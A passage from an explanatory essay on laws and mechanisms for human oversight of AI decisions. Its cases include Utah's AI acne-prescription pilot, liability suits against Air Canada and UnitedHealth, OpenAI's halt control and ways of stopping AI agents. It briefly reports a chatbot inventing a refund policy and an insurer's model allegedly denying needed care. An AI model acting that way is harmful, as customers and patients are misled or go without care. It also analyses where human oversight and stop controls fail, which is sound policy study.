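| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | The decision is still automated, so the bank needs one of the three exceptions |
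| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | February 2026 | The decision is still automated, but the bank can usually make it if it offers the safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | The software may still comply, because the developer only has to make oversight possible |

A small change in a law's wording can turn a duty to use judgment into a duty to allow it. The April 2026 version of AB 1979, a California bill on AI in health care, would have required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on software and that a professional used independent judgment when approving a decision, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The July version, described in the board's later analysis, requires only "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional retains the ability to use such judgment. A doctor who approves 200 recommendations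 an hour without reading them might satisfy the July version, though hardly the April one.

### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green argues that better wording won't fix policies that require human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and others require that their involvement be meaningful. Green finds that all of these depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they can't do reliably.

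He thinks these policies can be worse than useless because they can help faulty systems get adopted. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that wrongly accuses many people of fraud. If the agency had to let the software act alone, the public might object and the agency might not buy it. Requiring a caseworker to review every accusation makes the purchase look safe, even if the caseworker rarely catches a false one. When someone complains, the vendor can point out that its software only gives advice, and the agency can blame the caseworker, who serves as a moral crumple zone.

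Green instead proposes two stages of institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

The welfare agency could produce such evidence by giving caseworkers 500 old accusations whose outcomes it already knows, 100 of them false. If the caseworkers clear 80 of the innocent people and wrongly clear few of the guilty ones, the agency can argue that review makes the software safe. It can't argue this if they clear only 14 of the innocent people. The test should use ordinary caseworkers with an ordinary workload, because people may do better than usual when they know someone is timing and scoring them.

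Governments have mostly kept to the approach that Green criticises. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that keeping a human in the loop is now US policymakers' default safeguard, in both the White House's policy framework and new state laws.

### Reasons to keep the requirement

Even if Green is right that oversight often fails, dropping the requirement might not lead to anything better. An agency that no longer had to employ reviewers could keep the faulty software and save the reviewers' wages. Green's proposal avoids this only if lawmakers adopt all of it, and ending the oversight requirement would probably be cheaper and more popular with agencies than requiring tests and public approval.

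The evidence against oversight also mostly concerns people who routinely check a machine's output. Someone who hears an appeal, by contrast, deals with an applicant who has a reason to find the mistake and can supply facts the software never had, for example that a bank statement belongs to someone else with the same name. Such information seems to have helped the best judges overrule an algorithm successfully.

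Appeals also make better use of a reviewer's time. If a bank refuses 10,000 loans and has 100 hours for review, an employee can spend 36 seconds on each refusal. If only 2% of applicants appeal, she can spend half an hour on each appeal. But the bank will still miss mistakes that affect people who don't appeal, who may have the least time, money or confidence. It could spend some of the 100 hours checking a random sample of the other refusals.

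A person who hears appeals can be useful even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate. She can explain a refusal, tell her manager when the same strange reason keeps coming up, and refuse to take part in what she considers wrong, as police officers sometimes do. These benefits don't justify presenting her to the public as a reliable safety check. A sensible law could keep the right to a human hearing and still require evidence before anyone claims that routine human review prevents errors.

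### Liability for the deployer

Lawmakers can also leave the method of oversight to the company and hold it liable for the results. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that courts already do this. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that claim and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

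In a US case, families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over an AI model that they blame for wrongly denying care to elderly patients. They allege that the company knew the model was wrong 90% of the time and relied on patients being unable to appeal. The 90% figure is based on denials that patients got reversed, so it isn't an error rate for all denials. The court let the case proceed and ordered the company to disclose how the algorithm works, without ruling on whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong.

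Companies can't shift the blame by calling their software an agent. In law, an agent is someone who can owe duties to the person they act for. Better Markets cites the law professor Deborah DeMott, who argues that an AI system lacks the capacity to be one. Better Markets expects courts to arrive at something close to strict liability, in which a company pays for harm whether or not it intended or foresaw it. EU countries are due to apply a similar principle to manufacturers from 9 December 2026, under a new directive on defective products that includes software. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, but not harm such as being wrongly refused a loan.

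Liability law doesn't require anyone to keep human reviewers. If a bank finds that an automated check is more accurate than its staff, it will save money by dismissing them, and the law will have worked as intended. That is fine if reviewers are there only to catch errors, but liability doesn't help an applicant who wants a person to hear her case.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a rule that reduces human review as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI there to issue initial prescriptions for acne, which the company says is a first for the United States.

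In Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, an adult patient proves her identity, gives her consent, answers questions about her health and scans her face from five angles. The software analyses the images and scores the severity of her acne, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Within about 15 minutes it produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can choose only from topical treatments that the company has approved in advance. Severe cases go to a clinician. Patients check in every week, and those who aren't improving also move to a clinician, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

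ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians separately approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
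| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | None stated |

The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the later reviews as more frequent, with daily checks in stage two and weekly samples in stage three. A patient given the wrong cream might use it for six more days under a weekly check than under a daily one.

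Physicians are in the loop at first. In stage two, they can correct a prescription only after the patient has it, and in stage three, most cases don't involve them.

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust such rules for one product for a limited time, but the agency that regulates the industry must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and states that it isn't an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. It reports to the state every month, and state-vetted auditors can receive patient data with names removed. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026)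 reports that the state's wider programme includes outside evaluators.

Utah can't waive federal law. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the software is a medical device that needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration. She also asks whether federal law lets anyone but a human physician write the first prescription.

An earlier Utah pilot had divided state officials. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. A physician had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed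 the letter making that recommendation, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state included board members in planning the acne pilot.

A draft law that Utah's AI office posted on 24 November would define meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft also lists five things that don't count as meaningful review. By this definition, only stage one of the acne pilot involves meaningful review. The draft doesn't ban the later stages, but it would hold the company responsible as a health care provider and wouldn't shield it from malpractice claims.

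### What Utah's samples could detect

If nobody suffers serious harm among $n$ patients, the state can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 patients, the limit is 3%, or one patient in 33. If stage two adds 500 more patients without serious harm, the limit falls to 0.5%. The next table shows how often a dangerous system would pass unnoticed, assuming that any harm appears quickly and somebody reports it.

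| True rate of serious harm | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 94% |

Stages one and two together would almost certainly expose a system that seriously harmed one patient in 100, but would probably miss a system that seriously harmed one in 1,000. If 50,000 people later used the second system, it would seriously harm about 50 of them. To be confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, the state would need to observe about 3,000 patients and find no serious harm.

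The 95% agreement target is also a loose test with 100 patients. A system that physicians would disagree with 7% of the time has a 29% chance of passing, although the chance falls to 6% if they would disagree 10% of the time. The physicians review prescriptions the AI has already written, so automation bias may make them agree more often. Nolla could avoid this by having them write their own prescriptions before they see the AI's.

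An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, however serious. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The rest might be harmless choices between two similar creams, or include a skin cancer that the AI mistook for a spot.

Suppose the system in stage three issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 1% of them unsuitable, and a physician checks 100. If a software update increases the error rate to 3%, she will find an average of three unsuitable prescriptions a month instead of one. If she raises the alarm whenever she finds at least three, she will miss the change in 42% of months, and raise a false alarm in 8% of months when nothing has changed. The separate review of side effects will catch some errors that the sample misses, but only if patients notice that something is wrong and report it.

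Fadul says Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could reveal much rarer errors if someone checked each result carefully. Sample sizes like these seem defensible for acne because the treatments are fairly mild and a patient can usually stop using a cream.

They would be a poor precedent for treatments where a mistake can kill. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and sees promise in using AI to treat urinary tract infections and influenza. The state would learn little about treating either illness from success with acne, so each new use should start again at stage one. Doctronic's pilot does something like this by counting the first 250 renewals separately for each class of drug. However, 250 renewals without serious harm would only show that the rate of serious harm is probably below 1.2%.

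### Halts and waiting periods

A rule can also give people more time by stopping a system or delaying its next action. Market halts pause trading for seconds or minutes. UK banks can hold a payment for up to four business days if they have good reason to suspect fraud, which gives them time to contact the customer.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a much faster control in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI can then leave the job stopped, which can give people days to investigate.

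But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so they cover the timing condition's time to act, but not the time to notice, understand and decide. If an employee takes ten minutes to recognise a problem, the model can keep working for ten minutes and 35 seconds. Even 35 seconds can be a long time, since Knight Capital's router would have made about 52,000 trades in that time. OpenAI has also cut off live internet access for its frontier training, which limits the damage a model can do before anyone gives the order.

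Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a much longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law requiring AI companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. People could test the stronger model during the wait. If a generation otherwise took six months, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by up to a third, and a 90-day wait by up to a half. Companies could reduce the lost time by doing other work in the meantime.

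Amodei's plan combines the wait with outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Without that power, evaluators who found a serious fault on day 50 of a 60-day wait couldn't stop the company from resuming on day 60. A fixed wait also can't guarantee that evaluators find every serious fault, because some may appear only after a model has done months of real work. A law that covers only some countries' companies would be hard to sustain, because those companies would fall behind rivals that don't wait.

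### Stopping and reversing AI agents

A legally required stop button works only if somebody knows which system to stop and can do so in time. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act doesn't fit agents well, because it treats an AI system as a product with clear boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk and distinct human roles. Most agents are AI systems under the Act, but they aren't necessarily high-risk ones. A company could buy a general office agent to arrange meetings, and an employee could later ask it to rank job applicants. The Act treats that work as high-risk, but the developer may not have designed the agent for it or for the oversight it requires.

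Responsibility for stopping an agent is also divided. The company that trained the model can cut off access to it, the developer that built the agent can disable its tools, and the company using it can cancel its passwords. But perhaps none of them knows everything the agent has done. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands, and argue that agents make it worse because these companies know such different things. Splitting enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could also delay a response. The researchers conclude that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to monitor agents effectively and intervene when necessary.

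Better Markets worries about many agents acting at once. In March 2023, people who had read alarming messages withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day and tried to withdraw roughly $100 billion more the next morning. If companies let agents manage their cash, and the agents use similar models, they might all decide to withdraw it within seconds. Regulators need hours or days to arrange emergency loans. Agents that withdrew $42 billion in 35 seconds would move an average of $1.2 billion a second, and even a halt as fast as OpenAI's would come too late.

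Nobody has seen such a bank run, and banks already limit how fast money can leave. But few US rules cover it. In April 2026 the US banking agencies revised their guidance on managing the risks of models for the first time in 15 years, but left out AI agents because the technology is changing so quickly.

A broad shutdown could also cause harm. In a UK survey of financial firms in late 2024, the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for over 40% of use. If a regulator ordered one of them to shut off a model to stop agents from draining a bank, the order would also stop agents that were paying salaries and checking for fraud at other firms.

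Reversing an agent's actions is harder still. Article 14 requires that people be able to reverse an output, which works for a loan refusal that a bank can correct the next day, but not for a transfer to a fraudster who has already withdrawn the cash. To prevent that loss, a law would have to apply before the agent acts, for example by requiring banks to hold any unusually large transfer by an agent until an employee has phoned the customer.
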